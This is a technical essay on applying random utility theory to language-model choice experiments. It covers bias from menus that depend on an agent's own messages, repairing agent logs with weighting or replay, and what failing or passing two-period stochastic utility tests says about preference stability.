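An agent that contacts a supplier also writes a message, and the supplier's offer may depend on the message. Suppose x is the product with faster delivery. After taking a from {a, b}, the agent asks about delivery times in exactly the runs where it would choose x. The supplier offers both products in 90% of the runs with this question and 30% of the runs without it.

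After the model takes a, the menu {x, y} follows in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of runs, and the share of these in which the model chooses x is 0.63/0.72 = 0.875 instead of 0.7. If the log records only "contacted a", the tester can weight these runs only by 0.72, which leaves the share at 0.875. Even with the correct figure for b, the estimated overall probability of x is then 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.12 = 0.645 instead of 0.54. If the log included the messages, the tester could weight by 0.9 and 0.3 separately and recover 0.54.

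Unrecorded text causes bias when it affects both the second choice and the menu. If it affects only the choice, it is another hidden source of variation and causes no bias.

An agent's next action can depend heavily on text that a list of its past actions leaves out. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied agents that moved files while background events locked and unlocked them. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, an agent based on Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when its earlier notes were still in the prompt and in 10 when they were not, although the prompts contained the same commands and events. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave agents reasoning written for a history with a different lock value, and the agents followed it even though it contradicted their own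 history.

If menus can depend on rankings in any way, random utility has no testable content. Wang (2026) proves this in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* by constructing a group of people for each menu and each option on it. The people in each group rank that option first and see only that menu. Everyone chooses their favourite, so the group sizes can be set to match any choice probabilities in the data.

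Wang's example is a food delivery platform where half the users prefer the sushi restaurant a to the pizzeria b, and the other half prefer b to a. The platform shows a new sushi restaurant, c, to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers, and nobody orders from it. Restaurant a's share of orders is 0.1 on the menu {a, b} and 0.9 on {a, b, c}, which looks like an extreme violation of regularity.

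The frequency of each menu still provides some information. Nobody orders from c, so every order shows whether the user prefers a to b. Exactly half of all users would therefore choose a from {a, b}. Wang shows that between 45% and 50% would choose a from {a, b, c}, so adding c cannot have increased the share of users who would choose a.

Wang also shows that data from several cities can identify the true shares exactly if tastes differ enough between cities and the platform uses the same rule everywhere. That rule must depend only on which option the platform expects the user to choose. Several language models with different preferences could perhaps replace the cities, but the environment would have to apply the same rule to all of them.

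### Decision trees and limited observability

In Frick and colleagues' model, a chooser faces a decision tree in which each option is a lottery over pairs of an immediate outcome and a next menu. The chooser has a random utility function in each period and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. The utility functions can be correlated across periods in any way, but past choices do not change them.

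In a tree, each choice leads to only a few of the possible next menus, so the data on later choices are incomplete. Frick and colleagues call this limited observability. Li avoids it by selecting menus exogenously.

Frick and colleagues' example is school choice. Parents who pick school 1 can then keep their child at home after school, pay for a private centre, or use the school's own programme. School 2 has no programme, so its parents have only the first two options. At school 1, 30% of parents choose the private centre, compared with 20% at school 2, even though school 1 offers more alternatives. If we pooled the parents, these shares would seem to violate regularity, but different kinds of parents may have chosen each school. The data also do not show what school 1's parents would do without the programme.

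Many schools allocate places by lottery, which helps to fill this gap. Suppose an application to school 1 succeeds with probability λ and otherwise leads to school 2. Under expected utility, the parents who apply are those who would pick school 1 if admission were certain, because applying changes the outcome only when it succeeds. The applicants who lose the lottery then show how school 1's parents would choose between home and the private centre.

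A tester could use the same method with the suppliers. If a request to b sometimes goes to a instead, some runs that chose b will reach {x, y}. The agent takes x in 30% of those runs, which supplies the missing term, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. However, the method assumes expected utility, which the human lottery experiment described earlier rejected. The message that redirects a language model may also affect what it chooses next.

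Four axioms characterise the general model:

- *Contraction history independence*, introduced earlier, says that removing options from the first menu does not affect later choices if it leaves the probability of the first choice unchanged.
- *Linear history independence* says that mixing every first-period option with the same lottery does not change what the choice reveals. In the school example, later choices cannot depend on λ.
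- *History-dependent random expected utility* applies the static axioms, including regularity, to the first period and to the second period after each history separately.
- *History continuity* limits how abruptly later choices can change when the first-period options change slightly. Jumps can occur only where the chooser had been breaking a tie.

Frick and colleagues prove that two-period choices satisfy these axioms if and only if some random sequence of utility functions produces them. The proof uses a special first menu in which each possible utility function has a different best lottery, so the choice reveals the utility function. After a choice from any other first menu, the second-period choice probabilities are a weighted average over the utility functions that could have led to that choice. In the supplier example, the 0.60 share of x after the agent takes a from {a, c} is such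 an average.

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) extends the theory to cases where the outcome of a choice also depends on an observed state of the world, such as a supplier's stock level. The data are still limited to histories that occur with positive probability.

### Choosing a supplier for its catalogue

A forward-looking agent may contact a supplier because of what it can order there. In Frick and colleagues' version for such choosers, the value of taking option s when it leads to menu B is

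U₁(s, B) = u₁(s) + δ E[max U₂(t) over t in B]

The first term is the value of the option itself, and the second is a discount factor δ times the expected value of the best later choice.

Suppose dealing with b is worth 0.5 and dealing with a is worth 0, but a stocks both x and y while b stocks only x. The job is equally likely to need x or y, and the agent does not yet know which. The right product will be worth 2 and the wrong one 0. With no discounting, contacting b is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and contacting a is worth 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent contacts a. If a runs out of y, contacting a is worth only 1, so the agent contacts b instead.

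A tester who records only the supplier would see the agent's preference reverse even though nothing about dealing with either supplier had changed. Treating "supplier a with both products" and "supplier a with x only" as different options would solve this, but it has the usual drawback of dividing options more finely.

If everything else is equal, such a chooser never picks a smaller catalogue over a larger one that contains it. Many statistical models of sequential decisions break this rule because they add independent noise to every action, even when two actions differ only in the menus they lead to. Sampling from a language model adds the same kind of noise. If the larger catalogue's label scores 1 higher than the smaller one's, a model sampling between the two labels at temperature 1 still picks the smaller catalogue 27% of the time, which would not mean that it prefers fewer options.

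This noise can also bias estimates. Frick and colleagues consider a problem where the chooser can take an option now or wait to choose from a wider set. They show that fitting the standard noisy model to a forward-looking chooser overstates the discount factor.

Making later menus independent of the first choice removes selection, but a forward-looking chooser may still consider those menus when making that choice. In *Repeated Choice*, Lu and Saito study menus that return after a fixed time whatever the chooser does. One example offers $3 for certain or a gamble with equal chances of $10 and nothing. Some choosers find the gamble more attractive when they will face it again, because tomorrow's result may make up for today's. In their numerical example, someone who would take the safe option in a single choice takes the gamble more than 80% of the time when the choice repeats. An analyst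 who ignored the repetition would conclude that this person likes risk.

The 28-cell design avoids the problem by not announcing the second menu. But a deployed agent can often predict what its actions will lead to and plan for this in its reasoning.

### Feedback between models and users

Recommenders have a similar problem, except that the model's output becomes someone else's menu. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes *RecLoop*, a simulation that runs in cycles. In each cycle, the recommender produces a list for each user, and a language model playing the user picks an item. The simulation adds the choice to the user's history and retrains the recommender on the new data. After the first cycle, the users' menus therefore depend on their earlier choices. Retraining also changes the recommender, so its outputs in two cycles come from different choosers.

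*EchoTrace* (2026) adds a way to vary the strength of the feedback. The recommender supplies a fraction α of the new interactions in the later data, and users' real activity supplies the rest. A tester could repeat an analysis at several values of α. If an apparent violation shrinks as α falls, the feedback is a more likely cause than the users' preferences.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 490 scenarios in which each message from a simulated user depended on the model's previous reply. A language model identifies what the reply did, such as asking a question or breaking a constraint. Fixed rules then decide how the user responds, and a language model writes the message. The nine tested models passed between 42.86% and 59.59% of the scenarios.

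This design would let a tester record what determined the next turn, which is often impossible with real users. But because the rules are fixed, the same reading of a reply at the same point in a scenario always leads to the same type of response, so weighting cannot recover what the model would have done after a different type. Adding a small random chance of a different response would make weighting possible.

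### Repairing the logs of deployed agents

The most reliable remedy is to randomise the menu at some steps. After the agent contacts any supplier, a program could occasionally offer both x and y. The tester sets the probabilities, so the weights are exact, but this works only where the tester controls the environment. A program can easily change a list of search results. If it shows the agent a file the agent did not open, however, it may have to explain why, and the explanation could affect the next choice. Random menus may also give real users worse results.

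Li, Bi and Ding measure how well the data match the target, which shows where extra trials would help most. They square each case's target share, divide by that case's share of the data, and add the results. A perfect match gives 1. In the example with stock probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target shares of a and b are 0.6 and 0.4, but their shares among the runs that reach {x, y} are about 0.93 and 0.07. The measure is about 2.7, so 1,000 of these runs are about as informative as 370 that match the target.

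Another 552 runs that take b and then reach {x, y} would restore the balance. The tester can't force the choice of b, because a forced choice gives no evidence about the agent's ranking. Since the agent takes b 40% of the time, the tester would need about 1,380 new runs. Li, Bi and Ding's method is similarly limited to trials that an agent could reach by acting in the environment. They tested it on a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and driving data, but it has not yet been shown to work on language models.

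Replaying transcripts can require far fewer new runs. A tester can take a saved run in which the model chose b, cut it off after that choice, and offer {x, y}. If the saved prompt is complete and the model has not changed, this is equivalent to offering {x, y} in the original run. But the log may omit the model's hidden reasoning, or the developer may have retired the model. If the model is an agent that changes files or places orders, the tester also has to restore the environment to its earlier state.

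The transcript should come from the same model. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares conversations containing models' own replies with conversations containing fixed turns from GPT-5.5. On one of its tests, models usually did better with the fixed history, apparently because their own earlier replies contained outdated information. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models sometimes recognise turns they did not write, or return to their usual answer despite them. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that outside edits to a model's reasoning had little effect, while replacements sampled from the model itself had much larger effects. A transcript from another source may therefore make a first choice seem less influential than it is.

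Longer replays have a further weakness, because the recorded user messages were responses to the original replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged" but kept the user messages the same. Across 2,973 conversations, average scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 63.7% of 237 conversations selected because the model had done badly, replacing one earlier reply could improve the result. These figures omit any effect the changed replies would have had on later user messages. In a long agent task, such effects could be much of the feedback the tester wants to study.

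Weighting needs no new runs, but the tester has to know how likely each menu was. When the agent's own searches or messages determine the menu, that probability depends on how the logged agent behaves. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these probabilities are usually unknown, because the logs may mix different models, prompts and versions. The probabilities also multiply over a long task, so the weights can become very large. If each of ten menus had a probability of 0.5, a single run would have a weight of 1,024.

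One response is to estimate the probabilities and cap the weights. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this with a cap of 50 for a pilot with 23 sessions. It evaluates each turn separately and does not claim to give an unbiased estimate of long-term results. Capping reduces the influence of rare runs but introduces bias. If {x, y} followed b only 1% of the time, each of those runs should have a weight of 100. Capping it at 50 would halve b's contribution, and the estimated share of x would be 0.60 instead of 0.54 once the weights were rescaled.

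The log alone usually cannot show whether it omits something that affected the menus. Randomising the menu at a few steps can provide a check. If the weighted share of x in ordinary steps differs from its share in the randomised steps by more than chance would explain, either the weights are wrong or the log omits something that influenced both the menu and the choice.

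## What a failed test shows about preference stability

Suppose a tester assigns the menus at random, runs the two-period test, and finds that the model's choices violate stochastic utility. Stochastic utility lets preferences change in almost any way between the periods, so whether the violation shows that the model's preferences are unstable depends on what "stable" means and on what else could have caused the failure.

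### Four degrees of stability

When both periods offer the same options, preference stability can mean at least four things. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | What it says | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | Every run uses the same ranking in both periods | Each menu always gives the same choice, and one ranking explains all the choices |
| Kept ranking | Each run draws a ranking and uses it in both periods | Stochastic utility holds, and the model always repeats its choice when it sees the same pair twice |
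| Unchanged distribution | A run's ranking may change, but each ranking is equally common in both periods | Stochastic utility holds, and each menu gives the same overall shares in both periods |
| Any joint distribution | Some distribution over pairs of rankings explains the choices | Stochastic utility holds |

Each claim implies those below it, and only the last is stochastic utility itself.

A language model that samples its answers gives every option at least a small probability, so it can satisfy the first claim only approximately. In fresh sessions, it cannot satisfy the second claim without also satisfying the first. For example, if it independently chooses a from {a, b} with probability 0.9 each time, it repeats its choice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of runs and reverses it in the other 18%. To keep a randomly drawn ranking, the model would need something that carries it forward, such as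 the text of its first answer.

Kashaev and colleagues call the second claim constancy. They prove that under constancy, choices that form a cycle have probability zero. With two periods, the only cycle is choosing s over t and later t over s. Offering each pair twice is enough to test constancy, because if stochastic utility holds and no run reverses a pair, the rankings in the two periods agree on every pair, so they are identical.

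The lottery experiment separates the second claim from the fourth, because the test did not reject the dynamic model even though 8% of the participants had not kept one ranking. Kashaev and colleagues suggest that participants made mistakes in valuing the lotteries, perhaps because they grew tired or were still learning. Such mistakes can be correlated over time and still fit the model, as long as their distribution does not depend on the menus.

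To check the third claim, the tester compares the model's first-period share for each option with its overall second-period share on the same menu. With three options, equal shares on every menu imply equal distributions over rankings. With four or more, two different distributions can produce the same shares, so the test can refute the claim but cannot fully confirm it.

Kashaev and colleagues use "stability" to mean marginal consistency, which a model can satisfy even if its preferences reverse completely.

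### A reversal that passes and a fixed ranking that fails

A model that always ranks a > b > c in the first period and c > b > a in the second passes the two-period test, because a joint distribution can put all its weight on that pair of rankings. Every comparison between options reverses, but the reversal does not depend on the first menu or choice.

The third claim holds even for the earlier chooser that starts with either of two opposite rankings with equal probability and then reverses, because both rankings are equally common in each period. An unchanged distribution is therefore weak evidence of whether the model will give the same answer twice in one conversation.

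A model that chooses uniformly at random also passes and has an unchanged distribution. Drawing a ranking for each period independently, with all six rankings equally likely, reproduces its choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid classify uniform choice as maximally rational, because someone who was indifferent between all the options could choose this way. They note that an earlier measure by Apesteguia and Ballester, which does not allow for indifference, classifies the same behaviour as the least rational. We cannot tell from the choice probabilities whether the model is indifferent or ignores the options.

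A model can violate marginal consistency to the largest possible degree even if it ranks a > b > c throughout and follows one constant rule, such as choosing the best option other than its last pick. Under this rule, the model chooses b from {a, b} after taking a from the first menu {a}, but chooses a from {a, b} after taking b from the first menu {b}. The overall share of a from {a, b} is therefore 0 when the first menu is {a} and 1 when it is {b}.

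| Model | Fixed ranking | Kept ranking | Unchanged distribution | Stochastic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a > b > c, then always c > b > a | No | No | No | Yes |
| Starts with either ranking, then reverses it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses uniformly at random | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always a > b > c, but never repeats its last pick | No | No | No | No |

In the last row, the language model has a fixed ranking, but that ranking alone does not explain its choices, so all four claims fail as accounts of the data. Turansick's consumption-dependent model also fits these choices, with option a falling to the bottom of the ranking once the language model has taken it. The choices do not distinguish a change in the ranking from a constant taste for variety.

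### From failure to instability

The inference from failure to instability has four steps:

1. The observed choices violate stochastic utility by more than chance would explain.
2. So no single joint distribution over pairs of rankings reproduces the model's choice probabilities.
3. If the model's preferences were stable, such a distribution would exist.
4. So the model's preferences are not stable.

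The argument is valid, but step 3 relies on several further premises. A model can have stable preferences and still violate stochastic utility if something besides its rankings affects what it chooses, as the rule against repeating does. All four claims in the first table imply stochastic utility, but each includes the assumption that the rankings explain the choices. The move from step 1 to step 2 relies on two more premises.

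One assumption of the test is that the tester chose the menus independently of the model's outputs. If the menus depend on those outputs, the model can appear to violate stochastic utility when it does not.

The options must also mean the same thing whatever the model chose first. Suppose the first menu is either {coffee grinder} or {kettle}, and the second is {whole beans, ground coffee}. A sensible buyer chooses whole beans after getting the grinder and ground coffee after getting the kettle. Marginal consistency fails completely, even though the buyer's preferences over complete sets of purchases never changed. The lottery experiment reduced this problem by paying each person for one randomly selected choice. A prompt could likewise tell the model that only one of its two choices will count. This would also help with the model that never repeats itself, since a taste for variety is no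 reason to switch if the model will receive only one option.

Carry-over need not involve preferences. A model might always prefer x to y, but repeat the letter of its last answer whenever that letter is on the new menu. Suppose the tester randomises the order of the options in both periods. After the menu {a}, the model's last answer was A, so it chooses whichever of x and y is now labelled A, and x's share is 1/2. After {a, b, c}, its last answer was C in a third of runs. The menu {x, y} has no C, so in those runs it chooses x, which raises x's share to 2/3. Using different labels in the two periods would remove the gap between these shares.

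Ties are another possible cause, because strict rankings leave them out. Suppose a model is indifferent between x and y in 20% of runs. If it breaks the tie in favour of x after {a, b} and in favour of y after {a, c}, x's share differs by 0.20 between the two cases. A gap caused only by ties cannot be larger than the share of runs with a tie, so ties alone could explain a gap of 0.40 only if they occurred in at least 40% of runs. To check, the tester can make x slightly better, for example by lowering its price. If ties caused the gap, the model should now choose x in all the runs that used to be ties, and the gap should disappear.

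If the gap remains after a small improvement, the model may be unable to compare x with y rather than indifferent between them. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that many experts don't consider incomplete preferences irrational. A model could have the same incomplete preferences in both periods, while its choices between options it can't compare depend on the first menu.

Going from step 1 to step 2 assumes that the data come from one model version. Pooling two versions is harmless here if each supplies the same share of runs in every cell, because a mixture of two joint distributions is also a joint distribution. But suppose the old version chooses x with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.3. If the old version supplied 70% of the runs that began with {a, b} and 30% of those that began with {a, c}, x's shares would be 0.65 and 0.45, and the tester would find a violation that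 neither version has on its own.

The last premise is adequate sampling, with enough runs and a correction for multiple comparisons.

If all these premises hold, a failed test shows that either the first menu or choice affected the second-period rankings, or the model was not choosing by rankings at all. This conclusion is narrower than "the preferences are unstable". Stochastic utility already allows preference changes that would have happened whatever the first menu was, so those changes cannot cause a failure.

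### Why failure might still be evidence of instability

A defender of the inference can accept all this and still say that the failure matters. People who rely on a model usually care about what it will choose, and a stable hidden ranking is of little use to them if the choices do not follow it. If asking an unrelated question first changes whether the model prefers x to y, then that preference is unstable in the sense that affects them. On this view, explanations such as carry-over describe how the instability happens and are not alternatives to it.

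*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* gives this reply some formal support. In its model, what past choices reveal about hidden preferences can affect both current utility and how preferences later develop. This feedback can produce choices that dynamic random utility cannot. The two theories are equivalent only when neither current utility nor the way preferences develop depends on what past choices reveal. We would expect a language model to fail the test if its preferences responded to its own behaviour in this way.

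A failed test is stronger evidence that a model's first choices change its later rankings when the test rarely fails for other reasons. Suppose a tester initially thinks such a change is 50% likely, and the test would fail 80% of the time if it occurs. If the test would fail only 20% of the time without the change, a failure raises the probability to 80%. If label copying, ties and similar problems would make it fail 60% of the time without the change, a failure raises the probability to only 57%. The controls described earlier are valuable mainly because they reduce how often the test fails when first choices don't change later rankings.

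The reply works for changes caused by the first menu or choice, but not for preferences that drift for other reasons. Such drift does not make failure more likely, so a failed test is not evidence of it. Calling every failure "instability" would also group the model that never repeats itself with one whose choices shift unpredictably, even though anyone who knew the first model's ranking and rule could predict all its choices.

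### Which failure supports which explanation

The conditions can fail in different ways, and each way points to different explanations.

| Failure | Explanation it supports | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Block-Marschak sums in the first period | The menu affects choices in a way no mixture of rankings explains | Repeat the menus in fresh sessions and compare results by position and menu size |
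| Negative joint sums, although each period's choices fit random utility | Seeing the first menu affected the second choice, beyond the effect of taking an option | Compare a first menu shown without a choice with a cleared context |
| Failed marginal consistency, with no negative joint sums | Taking an option changed the next ranking, or a constant rule links the two choices | Assign the first choice, and tell the model that only one choice will count |
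| Failed joint coherency, with both other conditions satisfied | The link between the two choices depends on which menus the tester pairs | Retest the menu pairs responsible, and test separability |

The tester should read the table from the top row down, because negative sums in the first period make some of the joint sums negative too. A failure in the first row is not evidence about how preferences change, since the model had made no earlier choice. The rejections for GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash are first-row failures.

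A static test that pools many turns of one conversation is the exception, because consumption dependence alone can cause the violation. Turansick (2023) finds in *Intertemporal Aggregation of Choice Data with Consumption Dependent Preferences* that fitting a random utility model to such data also gives biased estimates.

Negative joint sums also rule out Turansick's consumption-dependent model. If each period's choices fit random utility on their own, the most likely remaining explanation is that merely seeing the rejected options affected the language model's later choices.

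If only marginal consistency fails, the consumption-dependent model always fits. The tester can then use choice set independence to check whether the first choice alone can explain the effect. Whatever the result, the fit does not show that taking an option changed a ranking, because the consumption-dependent model also fits a constant rule against repeating a choice.

Choices can violate joint coherency alone only when both periods have at least four options. Kashaev and colleagues explain that when neither period has a unique representation, the static inequalities applied across periods still allow "nonrational preference profiles", patterns of behaviour that no pair of rankings produces. Li's joint coherency condition excludes these patterns.

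Testing separability shows what kind of failure occurred. If some distribution over pairs of choice rules fits the data, the second choice need not have depended on the first menu, and the data failed the random utility test because some of the rules are not rankings. If no such distribution fits, the choices were linked in a way that two rules fixed in advance cannot explain. This kind of failure may involve only a few of the menu pairs, so the tester should confirm it with new runs of those pairs.

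History dependence is not in the table because it is compatible with stochastic utility.

### How large is the departure?

When x's share is close to 0.5 and each group has 100,000 runs, a difference of only 0.01 in that share between two first menus is more than four standard errors. With 50 runs in each group, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.20 either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would not rule out a substantial effect. The tester should therefore report this interval whether the model passes or fails.

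When marginal consistency fails, the gap between x's shares is the smallest fraction of runs in which changing the first menu could have changed the second choice. If x's share from {x, y} is 0.54 after one first menu and 0.62 after another, the second choice must have changed in at least 8% of runs. The true figure could be higher, because switches from x to y cancel switches from y to x. It helps to compare the gap with the effect of a change that should not matter, such as rewording the second menu. If rewording moves x's share by 0.10, a gap of 0.08 between first menus does not suggest that the first choice has any special influence.

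How badly a model fails the test doesn't measure how much its preferences changed. The model that reverses its whole ranking is at distance zero from stochastic utility, while a model whose shares barely move can fail. To assess stability, a tester should also report how often the model repeats its choice from the same menu and how far its overall shares shift between the periods.

Ok and Tserenjigmid object to using the distance from random utility as a measure of rationality, because it treats every random utility model as fully rational. For their own index, they take each threshold λ between 0 and 1 and count an option as acceptable if its probability is at least λ times that of the most likely option on the menu. They then check whether a preference relation, possibly incomplete, explains the acceptable options on every menu. A model scores well if it passes this check for most values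 of λ.

This index catches some inconsistent mixtures that fit random utility, but random answers remain a problem. If a model usually chooses its favourite but sometimes chooses at random, its score first falls as the random choices become more common, then rises because its behaviour approaches indifference. No single index is likely to separate weak preferences from inconsistent ones, so the tester should also report the choice probabilities.

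### Why passing is also weak evidence

A model that passes the test may still not be choosing by rankings. Caliari and Petri (2024) prove in *Irrational Random Utility Models* that choices which fit random utility can often come from a population in which everyone is irrational. They call a chooser irrational if no strict ranking explains what that chooser would pick across all menus.

In their example, half the diners rank chicken over steak over frogs' legs, and the other half rank steak over chicken over frogs' legs. Two equal groups of irrational diners would produce the same totals. One group chooses chicken when the only alternative is steak but switches to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu, and the other group does the reverse. Chicken and steak still each get half the choices on both menus.

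The example depends on the even split. If 51% choose chicken on each menu, with and without frogs' legs, at least 2% must choose it both times, and those diners follow a ranking with chicken first. Caliari and Petri generalise this into limits called correlation bounds. With three options, each option appears on three menus of two or more options. If its shares on those menus add up to more than 2, the excess is the minimum share of choosers who follow a ranking with that option first. If no option's total exceeds 2, it is possible that nobody follows a ranking.

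The earlier example of a model that satisfies stochastic utility meets these bounds exactly. Option a's first-period shares are 0.6 from {a, b}, 0.8 from {a, c} and 0.6 from {a, b, c}, which add up to 2. The following three choice rules produce the same first-period shares as the original rankings on every menu.

| Share of runs | From {a, b} | From {a, c} | From {b, c} | From {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
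| 0.4 | b | a | b | a |
| 0.2 | a | c | b | a |
| 0.4 | a | a | b | b |

No ranking of the options produces any of these rules. Under the first, the model chooses a from all three options but b when only a and b are available. Offering all four menus in one conversation cannot settle whether the model follows such a rule, because each answer could affect the next.

Irrational choosers could often have produced the same data. They always could have if no ranking has a probability above 1/4, as with uniform random choice. The problem becomes almost universal as the number of options grows. For any choice probabilities that fit random utility on all menus of five options, there are others within 1/25 that wholly irrational choosers could produce. With 18 options, the number in the Apple Watch test, that limit is about 0.000004.

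Data can also fail the test when nearly everyone follows a stable ranking. Suppose everyone prefers both chicken and steak to frogs' legs, and chicken's share rises from 98% to 99% when frogs' legs join the menu. This violates regularity, so random utility fails, but at least 97% of the diners chose chicken both times and follow a ranking. Caliari and Petri conclude that tests based only on distance from random utility can lose information about the individual choosers. They give a consumer demand example in which one dataset fails the test with exactly 10% of buyers irrational, while another passes even though the irrational share could be anything from 0 to 50%.

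A second period can make a pass more informative. In the earlier example, 54% of runs end with *x*. The probabilities of choosing *a* and then *x* are 0.42, 0.48 and 0.42 for the three first menus that contain *a*, which add up to 1.32. If none of the runs that end with *x* followed a ranking that puts *a* first, the total could be at most 2 × 0.54 = 1.08. So at least 24% of all runs must follow such a ranking and end with *x*. By the same calculation, at least another 10% must follow a ranking that puts *b* first and end with *y*.

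The data from both periods together imply that at least 34% of runs follow a ranking in the first period, whereas the first-period data alone were compatible with none doing so. This calculation assumes that the first menu does not affect the second choice. The second-period data do not raise the minimum when the two choices are independent, as they are in fresh sessions. Even with the higher minimum, up to 66% of runs might not follow a ranking in the first period, although the model passes both of Li's conditions.
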